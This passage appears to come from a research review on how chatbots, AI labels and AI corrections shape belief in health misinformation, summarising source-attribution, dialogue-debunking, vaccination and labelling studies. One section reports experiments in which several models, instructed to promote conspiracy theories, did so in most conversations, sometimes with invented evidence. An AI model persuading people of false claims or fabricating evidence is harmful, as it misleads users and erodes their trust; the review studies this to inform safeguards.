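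This result helps explain why people who read unlabeled answers can prefer a chatbot's while people who know the source prefer a doctor's. People using a real chatbot see both its writing and its name, so the appeal of the writing may offset some of their distrust of the name. But whether a chatbot's writing is more appealing depends on the texts being compared. In an earlier survey by Beckmann and colleagues, 294 Germans rated eight unlabeled arguments for flu vaccination, four from ChatGPT and four from health institutions. The respondents rated the institutions' arguments as stronger and more correct overall. The team had entered simple questions into a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3, and its arguments tended to be shorter and less descriptive. Current assistants write better, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would compare now.

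### Chatbots against unnamed sources

Comparing chatbots with doctors can make chatbots look less persuasive than they are, because much of what people read in a feed comes from accounts they know nothing about. Some experiments instead compare text attributed to a chatbot with text that has no stated source. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 774 German adults read one of three short texts about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all three, and a nutritional scientist had checked them. Half the participants saw a note directly below the text saying that ChatGPT had written it, and the others saw no source.

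The note saying that AI was the source made no difference to how trustworthy, interesting or understandable readers found the text, or to whether they intended to follow it or pass it on. But only 41.5% of the people shown the note could say afterwards that the text came from AI. Those who could tended to be more educated and know more about nutrition. So the result is better evidence that readers overlook a source than that they don't care about it.

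In the flu experiment, by contrast, readers rated the argument 0.22 points lower on a five-point scale when it was attributed to ChatGPT than when it had no named source. One likely reason for the difference is that Beckmann and colleagues excluded people who misremembered the source, while the nutrition team kept them. People may also think harder about who is speaking when they read about a vaccine than when they read about snacks.

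Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues that measured whether 543 people adopted a corrected belief. Corrections from a government health authority worked better than those from a chatbot or with no stated source, which suggests that an authority's advantage can extend from ratings to beliefs.

Readers may also guess the source for themselves. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants read AI-generated health dialogues. About 62% correctly thought that AI was involved, 28% thought that both speakers were human, and the rest were unsure. The three groups gave almost identical credibility ratings (4.11, 4.18 and 4.10, respectively). The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the groups could have hidden an effect. Still, these guesses seem to have mattered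 little when no label drew attention to the source.

### ChatGPT on TikTok

In *Talking Abortion (Mis)information with ChatGPT on TikTok*, an early test on a real platform, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT four questions about unproven home remedies and turned each answer into two TikTok videos. One showed ChatGPT typing the answer. The other showed the same words over a still image, with nothing to indicate that a chatbot had written them. The account that posted the videos had no profile picture and no other videos, so the study compared the chatbot with an anonymous stranger.

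The researchers recruited 100 American TikTok users, showed half of them one version and half the other, and asked whether each video contained misinformation. TikTok then added a notice to all eight videos urging viewers to get the facts, and the researchers repeated the test with 50 new participants. The table shows how many times viewers answered yes.

| Video | ChatGPT shown | ChatGPT hidden | ChatGPT shown, with TikTok's notice | ChatGPT hidden, with TikTok's notice |
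|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prose answer | 3 of 25 | 4 of 26 | 4 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Second prose answer | 1 of 26 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Third prose answer | 2 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Rap | 1 of 26 | 8 of 23 | 7 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| All four | 7 of 101 | 20 of 98 | 15 of 100 | 19 of 100 |

Across the first round, viewers answered yes in 7 of 101 viewings (7%) when ChatGPT was visible and in 20 of 98 (20%) when it was hidden. If each answer had come from a different person, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 tries. That looks like strong evidence that viewers were less suspicious of a chatbot than of a stranger.

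But almost half of the 13-point gap comes from the rap. Without it, the figures are 6 of 75 (8%) and 12 of 75 (16%), and a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in eight. Some viewers who saw ChatGPT on screen seem to have taken the rap as a joke that made no real claims, while some who didn't see it thought the childish lyrics and bad grammar were signs of misinformation. The prose answers were cautious and told readers to consult a health professional, while the rap praised a remedy. Seeing the chatbot may therefore have made people least suspicious of the most misleading video.

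Even these odds overstate the certainty, because the same people judged more than one video. Sharevski and colleagues write that each participant saw four, but the first-round tables contain only 199 answers from 100 people, or about two each. Either way, someone who distrusts all of TikTok could give several yes answers. About half of the answers were "unsure", the most common response in both groups.

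The two versions also differed in more than their source. Some viewers mistook the text over an image for an advertisement, which would probably look suspicious whoever had written it. Calling a video misinformation when it contains mostly cautious advice does not necessarily show good judgment. The test therefore shows which version raised more suspicion, but not which one left people with more accurate beliefs.

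In the second round, the gap shrank to 15% against 19%. Most of the change was in the rap with ChatGPT visible, where yes answers rose from 1 out of 26 to 7 out of 25. TikTok's notice may have made people take the joke more seriously, but with 25 people in each group, chance differences between a few participants could have produced the same change. ChatGPT was also new at the time, and most participants had little experience with chatbots.

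### Why the results depend on the comparison

A chatbot can look like a weak source in one of these experiments and a fairly strong one in another, even if people's opinion of it stays the same, because the source it is compared with changes. A doctor has training and a licence to lose, and readers can hold a named doctor responsible for bad advice. A friend lacks that expertise but seems to want nothing in return. An anonymous account has neither expertise nor apparent selflessness, so a familiar chatbot can more easily seem credible beside it. Yun and Bickmore found that people rated health information from chatbots and from social media about equally, which would make sense if respondents thought of social media feeds as a mixture of doctors, friends and strangers.

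The likely effect on a particular person would therefore depend on whom they follow. Switching from a psychiatrist's videos to a chatbot's answers might make them slightly less willing to believe what they read, while switching from strangers' posts might make no difference or make them more willing.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people believe false advice, because nearly all the texts were accurate, cautious or about questions without a settled answer. Attributing advice to a chatbot could lower belief in true and false advice equally, which would leave people no better or worse at telling them apart. Landrum and colleagues acknowledge that clearly incorrect advice might produce a different pattern. Readers who know that chatbots invent things might be especially quick to reject an odd claim from one, or they might not know enough to tell that the claim is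 odd.

Finally, a fixed text leaves out a chatbot's ability to answer a reader's doubts. That ability may partly explain why chatbots weakened health-related conspiracy beliefs in the study by Ballot and colleagues.

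## Conversations with AI that weaken or strengthen false health beliefs

People often distrust the same vaccine for different reasons, and an AI assistant can respond to each reason. To test whether this changes beliefs, researchers measure people's confidence in a claim before and after they argue with a chatbot. These experiments do not compare the chatbot with a social media feed that presents the same arguments, so they provide only indirect evidence about which channel misleads people more. Some teams have compared a conversation with a page of text, which directly tests the effect of being able to reply.

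### The dialogue method

Most of these researchers use or adapt a method that Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). It has four steps:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible and explains what convinced them.
2. A language model turns this description into one sentence, and the participant rates their confidence that the sentence is true, from 0 to 100. People who answer below 50 leave the study, because they do not believe the theory.
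3. The participant and a chatbot exchange three rounds of messages. The chatbot has the participant's reasons and instructions to argue against the theory.
4. The participant rates the same sentence again.

A randomly chosen control group chats with the model about something unrelated, such as firefighters. The group's ratings show how much people's confidence in a belief changes when the model doesn't argue for or against it.

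A conspiracy theory blames an event on a secret plot by powerful people, so the method covers only part of health misinformation. A mother who thinks a vaccine caused her son's autism holds a false belief, but it is a conspiracy theory only if she also thinks health agencies are hiding the link.

The 2024 experiments had large effects (Cohen's d of 0.79 and 1.15). But Ballot and colleagues point out that only about 8% of participants in one sample chose a theory about health, while 15% chose the assassination of John F. Kennedy. A belief about the assassination may be easier to give up than one that has guided decisions about a child's health.

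### COVID-19 conspiracy theories

Ballot and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They analysed results from 554 people in the United States and Britain who had used chatbots before and had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. One group knew that it was debating an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.0. That group's confidence in the theories fell by an average of 7.06 points, while the control group's rose by 0.82 points (d = 0.63 for the difference between the groups). In the AI group, 12% of participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. The researchers estimate that nine people would need to have the conversation for one more to become sceptical of the theories.

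A third group debated the same system but believed it was talking to a person. The researchers described the partner as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make this believable, they delayed the replies, included occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Under both the human and AI labels, a second copy of the model rewrote each reply in a more human tone so that the style would not differ. Confidence fell by 5.88 points more under the human label, or almost 13 points in total.

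The team had predicted the opposite, expecting people to feel less need to defend themselves against a machine and to see it as more neutral. Instead, participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed person and felt slightly more pressure from it. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for 3.86 of the 5.88 points, or about two-thirds of the human label's advantage. However, participants rated their partner's neutrality after the debate, so those who had changed their minds may have rated their partner as more neutral for that reason.

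The machine heuristic seemed to help some people. Participants in the AI group who thought AI was better than humans at discussing their beliefs changed their minds more. But there were too few of them to give the AI label an advantage on average.

### Why two studies disagree about the label

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used almost the same method with conspiracy theories of all kinds. They found that the conversations reduced belief about equally whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

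Ballot and colleagues suggest that the health topic may explain the difference, because other research has found that people resist advice from machines more when their health is at stake. This is plausible, since the human label's advantage over the AI label (d = 0.30) is about as large as the advantage that doctors, nurses and professors had over chatbots in the experiments with fixed texts. They also suggest that opinions of chatbots may have worsened between the two studies, as people had more bad experiences with them and read more critical news, but they have no survey data to test this.

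Another possible reason is that Ballot's team removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. They could not remove similarly suspicious people from the AI group, because that group was not deceived. The remaining people in the human-label group may therefore have been more trusting than those in the AI-label group, and trusting people may be easier to persuade. The team found no difference between the 87 and the others in age, education or initial belief. The proportions of men and women differed, but adjusting for this did not remove the effect. None of these checks measured how trusting people were.

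By a rough calculation from the published statistics, about 181 people remained in the human-label group, so the 87 who were excluded would have made up about a third of the full group. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, the full group's average confidence in the conspiracy theory would have fallen by about 8.7 points, less than two points more than in the AI group. If they had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, the human label's advantage would have been about four points. To erase the advantage, the 87 would have had to become about five points more confident in the conspiracy theory. The human label probably did help, but perhaps by much less than 5.88 points.

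The human partner's supposed role may also have mattered. Boissin's participants thought they were talking to an expert, while Ballot's thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee. People who dislike the COVID-19 vaccine may see an expert as part of the medical establishment and a trainee as impartial. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that their three roles may have seemed unusually neutral. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare health and other topics in one experiment, use several human roles, and include every participant in the analysis.

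Neither team found that an AI label made the arguments more persuasive, as it should have if people were changing their minds because they saw the AI as an authority.

### What makes the conversations work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed features of the AI conversation one at a time to see which ones mattered. Their two experiments included 2,193 US adults, who chose their own conspiracy theories, so the results are not specific to health. The table shows the main versions of the conversation in the first experiment.

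| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| The AI tried to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 points |
| The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| The AI used no evidence or reasoned arguments | 3.8 points |

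Only the version without evidence clearly worked less well. In that version the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. Participants' own explanations also suggest that evidence mattered. Those who became less confident in their theory mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their particular claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those who did not change their minds complained of too little depth or evidence, and some thought the AI was biased.

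The second row of the table is the most relevant to everyday use, because ordinary assistants answer questions without being told to change anyone's mind. The result suggests that accurate, informative answers can weaken false beliefs too. However, most of the groups had only about 130 people, so the researchers could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points or more. Telling people about the AI's aim, for example, might have weakened the effect by a few points without the researchers detecting it.

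The researchers also tested whether the method depends on trust in AI. They combined the second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversation. Each extra point of trust added about two points to the effect, but even people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below the average) became 10.7 points less confident than similar people in the control groups.

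These results make the label dispute less important. A chatbot that people regard as biased loses some influence but keeps most of it if it has a good reply to the reason they gave. This helps explain why an AI label slightly lowers the credibility of health advice without stopping people from believing it.

### Conversation against written text

If evidence is the main reason these conversations change beliefs, reading it might work as well as arguing about it. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, some participants had the usual conversation, while others received one message that the AI had written in reply to their reasons. Compared with the control group, confidence fell by about 13 points after the conversation and 10 points after the single message. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, although the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 100%. About 5%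 of people quit the conversation before the end, compared with fewer than 1% for the message.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with leaflets that health agencies already use. HPV is a virus that causes most cervical cancers. The participants were 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the vaccine or might not have had it. On average, they rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

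About a week later, one group of parents read nothing, while the others spent at least three minutes either on their own government's information about the vaccine or talking to GPT-4o. One chatbot group got replies in GPT-4o's usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other got replies of no more than three sentences. Both versions of the chatbot were given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

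Compared with reading nothing, the government text raised intentions by a d of 0.53, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the brief, conversational chatbot by 0.33. These figures are larger than the ordinary d because the researchers divided by the variation that remained after accounting for parents' initial answers, but the ranking is unaffected. Parents rated the usual chatbot as more empathetic than the government text, but it was not more persuasive. The results give no sign that a chatbot's ability to respond to a parent's own worry makes it more effective than a good leaflet.

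Of the parents who started the session, 39 in the usual-chatbot group and 33 in the conversational-chatbot group left without answering the main question, compared with nine in the leaflet group. Those who left were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, but in practice a health agency would have no influence on parents who closed the chat.

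Conversation had some advantage for conspiracy theories and none for the HPV vaccine, possibly because the reasons for skipping a vaccine, such as safety, cost or the child's age, are predictable enough for a short leaflet to cover most of them. Conspiracy theories vary too much for a leaflet to anticipate them all. If this explanation is right, the AI's advantage comes from finding the right evidence for one person, which it can do in a single message. A parent with an unusual worry might still gain more from a chatbot than from a leaflet.

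Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier American trial by Xu and colleagues that appears to contradict theirs. In that trial, conversations with a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions more than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, which could explain the difference.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that matched the content of the two formats more closely, though it tested election rumours rather than health claims. In October and November 2024, the researchers gave 5,432 registered US voters information from an AI, either as an article or in a chat, before showing them false claims about voter fraud or inaccurate voter lists. The information reduced agreement with the rumours by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10,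 and the article worked about as well as the chatbot. The researchers assigned 4,808 people to the chatbot and only 624 to the article because they wanted precise results for chatbots, so the experiment could have missed a small difference between the formats.

In the available study of ChatGPT and misconceptions about flu vaccination, *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 149 American students used ChatGPT to evaluate information about the vaccine, including common myths. Their average misconception score fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale, and their attitudes to the vaccine improved. The study had no control group, such as students who only read the information, so it is unclear how much of the change came from ChatGPT and how much from answering the same questions twice. Telling students that ChatGPT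 was more or less credible made no difference.

The comparisons suggest that being able to reply adds little to good written evidence. A chatbot's main advantage over a feed may be that it gives people relevant evidence when they ask, whereas a feed shows them whatever ranks highest. If so, corrections posted in feeds would be weaker mainly because they cannot address each reader's reasons for believing a claim.

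### When the AI argues for a false claim

AI persuasion can also strengthen false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so that an AI could move their belief in either direction. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. The topics were not specifically about health, and 91% of the theories were false according to an automated fact-check.

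The table shows the average change in confidence on the 0 to 100 scale. The first three rows come from three separate experiments with versions of GPT-4o, and the other rows come from the fourth.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | –12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | –12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | –11.0 |
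| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | –17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | –25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | –18.5 |

On average, standard GPT-4o was almost as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Its ordinary safeguards rarely stopped it from promoting the theory, which it tried to do in 97% of the conversations. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

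People also liked the misleading AI more than the one that argued against the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information and found it more collaborative. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. One reason may be that participants already half believed the theories, so the misleading AI seemed to agree with them. These results support Nan's fear that people will not notice when a fluent answer is wrong.

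Accurate arguments had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against the theory moved 40 points or more in the direction argued, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Misleading conversations tended to make people think a theory might have some truth to it, while accurate ones led a smaller number to abandon it.

The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and hardly affected the AI's ability to debunk. In about 15% of those conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it. Without any such instruction, GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and people's confidence in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Companies can therefore build assistants that resist requests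 to mislead, but the results for Claude, Gemini and Grok show that not all companies had done so.

GPT-4o could raise belief even when it used mostly true claims, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points in the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination may have worked similarly on Facebook. An audit that checks each sentence of a chatbot's answer would miss this kind of error, just as fact-checkers miss true but misleading posts.

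Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. A new user who expects a chatbot to be objective may therefore be the easiest both to mislead and to correct.

In all of these experiments, the AI was instructed to persuade. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions, and a single error in a long answer may affect beliefs much less than three rounds of determined argument. The experiments show how much harm a company or malicious operator could do with a chatbot, and perhaps what a chatbot could do if it kept agreeing with a user's suspicions, but they do not show how much harm assistants now cause.

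### From a private chat to a public post

Beliefs that people form in a chat can reach others through social media. In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by about 22 points. After Claude and Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour rose by between eight and nine points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

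People apparently hesitate to repeat in public a claim they have only just begun to believe. If the same is true of health claims, private chats with AI may, on balance, reduce the number of false posts on social media. But the participants wrote only hypothetical posts, so nobody risked embarrassment or gained any likes.

### Reading a false conversation instead of having one

People seem better at recognising pseudoscience when they read someone else's conversation with an AI. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* describes an experiment in which 99 Polish students each read one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health. On a seven-point scale, they rated the credibility of the accurate dialogue at 5.30 on average, compared with 3.73 for one claiming that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and 3.36 for one claiming that electromagnetic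 fields from muscles realign nerves.

The difference between the ratings of the two pseudoscientific dialogues was small enough to be due to chance. The students noticed that something was wrong but did not distinguish a doubtful claim from an absurd one. Students more willing to admit that their own health beliefs might be mistaken rated both pseudoscientific dialogues lower but rated the accurate one no differently from other students.

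These students had no personal stake in the conversation, and the AI was not replying to their worries. The researchers measured credibility once, after reading, so they could not tell whether anyone's beliefs had changed. The results still suggest that people do not accept every fluent answer, though their judgment may be weaker when the AI addresses a theory they already half believe, as it did for the participants studied by Costello, Pelrine and their colleagues.

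### Correcting a chatbot's mistakes

In the conspiracy experiments, a correction followed each misleading conversation so that participants would not be left with false beliefs. Participants learned that the AI had misled them and then talked to another copy of the model, which rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their confidence fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% sure about aircraft trails ended at 10%. A false belief that is only a few minutes old seems easy to reverse when someone admits the deception, but in everyday use nobody may ever tell the user that an answer was wrong.

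Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared three ways of correcting a chatbot's false health claim. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite dishes. Drew then claimed either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who cannot fall asleep should stay in bed, and participants rated how strongly they believed it. Later, one group read a correction on a web page, another got it from a chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the third got it from Drew.

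Belief in the false claim fell by about the same amount in all three groups, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. The groups differed mainly in what they then thought of Drew. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry made it and 4.76 when the web page did. Several participants took Drew's admission as a sign of honesty, while some in the other groups reinterpreted Drew's friendliness as an attempt to manipulate them.

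The experiment was small, and its statistics imply that only 102 people were analysed. Every group received a correction, and nobody rated the claims before Drew made them, so the results do not show how much Drew's error had raised belief. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that an admission of error teaches users to be careful. A chatbot that corrects one mistake may keep enough trust for the user to accept the next one. Corrections are also limited to the errors that the assistant or the user notices.

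### How long the effects last and whether anyone acts

Most of the experiments measured beliefs within minutes of the conversation. Three teams went back to their participants later, with different results.

| Team | What they measured | Result at the last follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Little change in the effect after two months |
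| Linegar and colleagues | Belief in election rumours | About 60% of the effect remained after roughly a week |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Intention to vaccinate a child against HPV | No effect of either chatbot after 45 days, but a small effect of the government text |

In the HPV trial, the usual chatbot's effect had disappeared after 15 days, while the government text still had an effect of d = 0.17 after 45 days. The researchers warn that they had fewer participants than planned, which makes small effects hard to detect so long afterwards. But any lasting advantage of the chatbots over the text should have shown up as a tendency in their favour.

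A change of belief may last longer than a change of intention because it needs no further action. Someone who has learned why a conspiracy theory is wrong only has to remember the explanation, but a parent who intends to vaccinate a child has to find a clinic, make an appointment and perhaps pay. Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in the number of children parents reported vaccinating after either the chatbots or the government text. They also mention a colorectal cancer screening trial in which a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test but not to have a colonoscopy, which demands much more of the patient.

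No one seems to have tracked people over time after an AI persuaded them of a false claim, because researchers must correct them immediately. Ballot's team did not report a later follow-up either. If readers forget a source sooner than its message, as Hovland and Weiss's results suggest, the advantage of the human label might disappear within weeks.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a chatbot changed behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China, to usual care or two weeks' access to a chatbot about the HPV vaccine. They analysed answers from 2,671 parents of girls in these classes. In the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% under usual care, or about one more girl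 for every 19 families given access.

Most of these parents had only booked an appointment. In the chatbot group, 75 had an appointment and 17 had a daughter who had been vaccinated, compared with 24 and one in the other group. The chatbot also raised the share of parents who consulted a health professional about the vaccine from 18% to 49%, and slightly improved their ability to recognise false rumours. But it had no detectable effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine.

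This suggests that the chatbot helped willing parents act more than it persuaded doubters. Over 70% of the parents were already willing to vaccinate, and many asked the chatbot about cost, availability and booking. The trial compared the chatbot with usual care, so a good leaflet or a reminder with a booking link might have worked as well. Parents typically logged in only once, for about three minutes, roughly as long as the parents in Sehgal's trial spent with their chatbots. Behaviour changed in only one of the trials, perhaps because parents had access for longer, because it took place in China, or because there was no competing text.

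Trials of flu vaccination have reported larger effects. In *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a trial among South Asians in Hong Kong, about 68% of the chatbot group had a flu vaccination within three months, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers cite another chatbot programme in the city, for people aged 65 or older, in which the figures were 50.5% and 35.5%. The 66-point gap in the first trial is so much larger than those in the other trials that something besides the chatbot's arguments, such as practical help with getting the vaccine, probably contributed.

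## AI labels and AI corrections on social media posts

In most of these experiments, the chatbot talked to one person in private. AI also appears in social media feeds, where it writes posts, supplies presenters for videos and replies to other people's claims. A parent might see a vaccine myth written by ChatGPT and then a video in which an AI-generated doctor rebuts it. Regulators want labels that tell people when AI made a post, but a label protects readers only if it makes them doubt false claims rather than true ones. Experiments on AI labels and corrections compare labeled posts with unlabeled ones, or AI correctors with human ones. None gave another group the same claims in a private chat, so any conclusion about which channel misleads people more is an inference.

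### Credibility and discernment

Suppose people read true and false health posts, all written by AI, and rate their belief in each from 0 to 100. The table shows how three imaginary labels might affect those ratings.

| | Belief in true posts | Belief in false posts | Average belief | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Label that makes people doubt everything | 50 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
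| Label that makes people check claims | 58 | 22 | 40 | 36 |
| Label that distracts people from the claims | 42 | 38 | 40 | 4 |

Every label lowers average belief by 10 points, so a researcher who reported only overall credibility would rate the labels as equal. A researcher who tested only true posts would see belief fall by 10, 2 or 18 points, depending on the label, but would not learn how well each label protects against false posts.

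A label that lowers belief in true and false posts equally leaves discernment unchanged, but it can still do harm when most posts are true. If 15% of posts are false, as in Science Feedback's Facebook sample, a label that lowers belief in every post by 10 points removes a total of 850 points of belief from the 85 true posts in every 100 and 150 points from the 15 false ones.

### A label that made false posts more credible

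In a Chinese experiment, labelling posts as AI-generated left readers unable to tell true ones from false ones. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-4 had written four accurate posts and four false ones about food safety, heart health and eye disease, based on rumours from an official debunking site. The survey software randomly chose which posts carried a red line at the top with the words "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated the credibility of each post from 1 to 5.

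In the researchers' statistical model, the label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by 0.71. Without the label, readers rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Labeled posts therefore got almost the same rating whether they were true or false. The simplest explanation is that readers reacted to the label and paid less attention to the text. Lin and Zhang suggest instead that the machine heuristic made false claims seem objective, while the absence of a human expert made true explanations seem less authoritative. They did not ask participants for their reasons, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

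The AI label raised the credibility of false food-safety posts even among people with relatively negative views of AI, by 0.69 points compared with 1.42 among people with relatively favourable views. It lowered the credibility of true food-safety posts by 0.44 points among people with negative views and by 0.19 among those with favourable views. The label's effect on false posts was probably weaker for illness than for food. Among people with average attitudes to AI, the effect was 1.05 points for food, which implies about 0.4 for heart and eye disease if the two topics average 0.71.

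The researchers used only four false posts, all chosen from ones that people in a pretest had found fairly unconvincing. Their credibility ratings had room to rise, so a label that merely distracted readers would have brought the ratings of true and false posts closer together. Distraction alone would not explain why the ratings of false posts changed more than three times as much as those of true posts. The experiment also removed names, profile pictures and likes, and it measured credibility rather than belief change.

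The Chinese setting may matter too. The researchers note that Western studies have mostly found that AI labels lower ratings, and they suggest that official enthusiasm for AI in China encourages people to see it as objective, but they did not test anyone outside China. Their participants were also young and well educated (85% had at least a bachelor's degree), and they took part in spring 2024.

### Images, and posts that escape the label

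Labels on images seem to work better at reducing belief in the false posts that carry them, but they have side effects. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts with AI-generated or human-made pictures. Labels made participants less likely to believe false claims with AI-generated pictures, but more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures and more hesitant about true claims with labeled AI pictures.

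An AI label describes how a picture was made, but a false vaccine claim can just as easily accompany a real photograph of a child. AI labels may have a side effect similar to the implied truth effect found in research on fact-check warnings, in which readers trust posts without warnings more when other posts carry them.

The size of this side effect matters because platforms miss many AI posts. Let c be the share of false AI posts that carry a label, a the number of points by which the label lowers belief in them, and b the number of points by which belief in the unlabeled ones rises. Average belief in false AI posts then changes by

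(1 − c) × b − c × a

Labeling does more good than harm on these posts only if the drop for labeled posts (a) is more than (1 − c) / c times the rise for unlabeled ones (b), where c is the share of posts labeled. If a third are labeled, the drop has to be more than twice the rise. Science Feedback found that only 16.5% of AI-generated false posts in Europe carried labels, and at that share the drop has to be more than about five times the rise. This assumes that an unlabeled AI picture benefits in the same way as a human-made one, which seems likely if readers cannot tell them apart.

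For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and annotated 500 of them by hand. They used search terms such as "war" and "flood", none of which targeted health. Platforms had labeled 33% of the deepfakes (realistic but false images or videos) that the researchers identified on these sensitive subjects. The team also uploaded pictures and videos from ten AI tools. Platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, ranging from 82% on Instagram to 41% on X, although 15 of the 17 original files carried a machine-readable sign of their origin.

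The rules also leave gaps. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required makers of AI tools to embed machine-readable marks in the tools' output, with a four-month grace period for existing systems. People who use the tools to make deepfakes must disclose it, unless they act in a purely private capacity. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require creators to disclose realistic AI content, mostly pictures, video or audio, but X does not. If an influencer wrote a detox post with ChatGPT and put it over a real photograph, none of these platforms would seem to require disclosure. The text labels that Lin and Zhang tested are therefore more relevant to China, which requires service providers to mark AI-generated content generally.

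### When a health agency discloses AI

Long and colleagues tested AI labels from a source that most participants trusted, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In December 2024, 1,500 US adults read four real CDC posts about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. One group saw the posts unchanged, and another saw them with a statement that the agency had not used AI. A third group saw a badge stating that AI had edited the posts, and a fourth saw a badge stating that AI had generated them. The last group saw the unchanged posts and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI and had decided not to disclose it. As far as the researchers knew, people had written all of the posts.

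Disclosing AI use at the start lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale (d of about 0.2). Disclosing that AI had edited a post lowered credibility as much as disclosing that AI had generated it, and denying the use of AI did not make posts significantly more credible than not mentioning it.

People who saw an early disclosure also learned less. The paper reports a 17% loss, but this seems to be a drop in the odds of answering a question correctly, so it probably overstates the effect. Participants answered 79% of the questions correctly on average, and 17% lower odds would reduce that to about 76%, a loss of roughly three percentage points.

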